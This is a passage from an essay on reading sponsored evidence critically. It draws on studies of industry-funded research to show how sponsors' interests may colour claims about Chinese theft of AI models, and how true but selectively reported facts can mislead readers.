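| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If 60 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of every 100 industry studies would. The effect is substantial, but industry studies are still far from worthless. The estimate for harms is too uncertain to support a conclusion. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for overall conclusions.

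Sloppy methods did not explain the difference. Industry studies were about as sound as the others on most of the standard checks, and they more often reported satisfactory blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. A company might instead get good results by comparing its drug with a weak alternative, or by choosing to test the drugs most likely to work. Choosing promising drugs would produce more favourable results without distorting them, but the reviewers concluded that there was an industry bias that the usual checks miss.

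The size of the effect varies by field. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the study. Among interventional studies, which include human trials, none of the 16 funded only by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with 7 of the other 19.

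The results of animal research on statins, a type of heart drug, were partly the opposite. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in studies without industry funding. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-funded studies reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of the 28 others. That difference could be due to chance, but together with the Cochrane figures it suggests that sponsors may influence researchers' conclusions more than their measurements.

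These numbers don't carry over directly to warnings about China. The risk ratio of 1.27 can't be put into Bayes' rule, because it compares sponsored with unsponsored studies, and the rule requires a comparison of true with false claims. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most clinical trial reports declare who paid, so analysts can sort them cleanly, and that trials in one area are often similar enough to combine. But many think tanks don't name their donors, and reports on Chinese hackers have no standard outcome to compare. A developer's interests are also more mixed than a drug company's, because a warning that spies could steal its models makes its security look bad.

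A threat report can probably follow sound methods and still favour its sponsor, so RAND's footnotes don't settle whether its funding affected its conclusions. It probably makes sense to read the evidence in such a report before the recommendations, and to check whether it supports them.

### Five kinds of evidence

The warning about Chinese theft combines claims that the threat exists, that it is large, and that a certain remedy should follow. A source's interest can weaken the evidence for one of these claims without affecting the others. The table gives a judgement of how much that interest should reduce a reader's trust in each case.

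| Evidence | Existence | Size | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conviction | Very little | A lot, if used to suggest how common theft is | Not at issue |
| Company telemetry (a developer's records of how customers use its service) | Somewhat | A lot | Not at issue |
| An intelligence judgement without reasons | A lot | A lot | Not at issue |
| A loss estimate | Very little | A lot | Indirectly, through size |
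| A policy recommendation | Not at issue | Not at issue | A lot, unless readers can check the argument |

Linwei Ding's conviction for stealing trade secrets doesn't depend on whether the FBI wanted a success, because his lawyers could contest the case against him. The judge also threw out the espionage counts, which shows that the court did not simply accept the government's case. But prosecutors decide which suspects to charge. If they look harder at Chinese engineers than at others, convictions of Chinese engineers will make up a misleading share of the total, even if every conviction is correct.

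Anthropic would take a serious risk by inventing thousands of false accounts, since an employee could expose it. Its interest could more easily affect the total it reports, because the company decides which accounts look coordinated and whom to blame for them.

The agencies gave no direct evidence for their statement that distillation happened "likely with Chinese government awareness", so readers can judge it only by the agencies' reputation. The statement is still some evidence, because the agencies have much more expertise than a lobbyist and may have excellent secret evidence. It would be stronger evidence if they had a public record of similar judgements that later proved right or wrong.

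A loss estimate such as the $600 billion figure is weak evidence that theft happens, because whoever calculates the loss assumes that it does. An author with a stake in the claim can make the total many times larger by choosing among several defensible assumptions, without stating anything false.

An author's interests matter most in policy recommendations, but these are also the claims readers can best check for themselves. For example, a reader needs no secret information to see that limiting China's chips doesn't stop a Chinese company from sending questions to Claude. Knowing who gains helps the reader decide what to look for, such as a cheaper remedy the author didn't mention. If the argument still holds after that check, the author's profit is no reason to reject it.

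### True statements that add up to a false picture

A source can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose a security company knows of 12 attempts to steal AI models, of which three came from China, five from criminals, three from employees and one from another government. It publishes detailed accounts of only the three Chinese cases, and every detail is correct and can be checked. Readers have good evidence that Chinese hackers try to steal models, but they may conclude that nearly all attempts come from China, when three-quarters came from elsewhere.

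In Milgrom's version of this problem, the buyer can take in only a few facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A careful buyer allows for this by assuming that every fact left out is no better than the worst one reported. He can do this because he knows how many facts there are. Someone who reads about three cases of Chinese espionage usually doesn't know whether they were chosen from four or four hundred.

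Fact-checking won't correct this kind of distortion, because there is no false statement to find. Readers need to know how the author chose the examples and what the full list contains. They can also look for facts that don't help the author's case. Andrew Lohn's testimony included reasons to doubt that China would steal the models, which makes it less likely that he picked only the alarming evidence.

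People who play the threat down can be selective too. A reader who saw only stories like the one in People's Daily about paid influencers could easily conclude that the whole threat was an advertising campaign.
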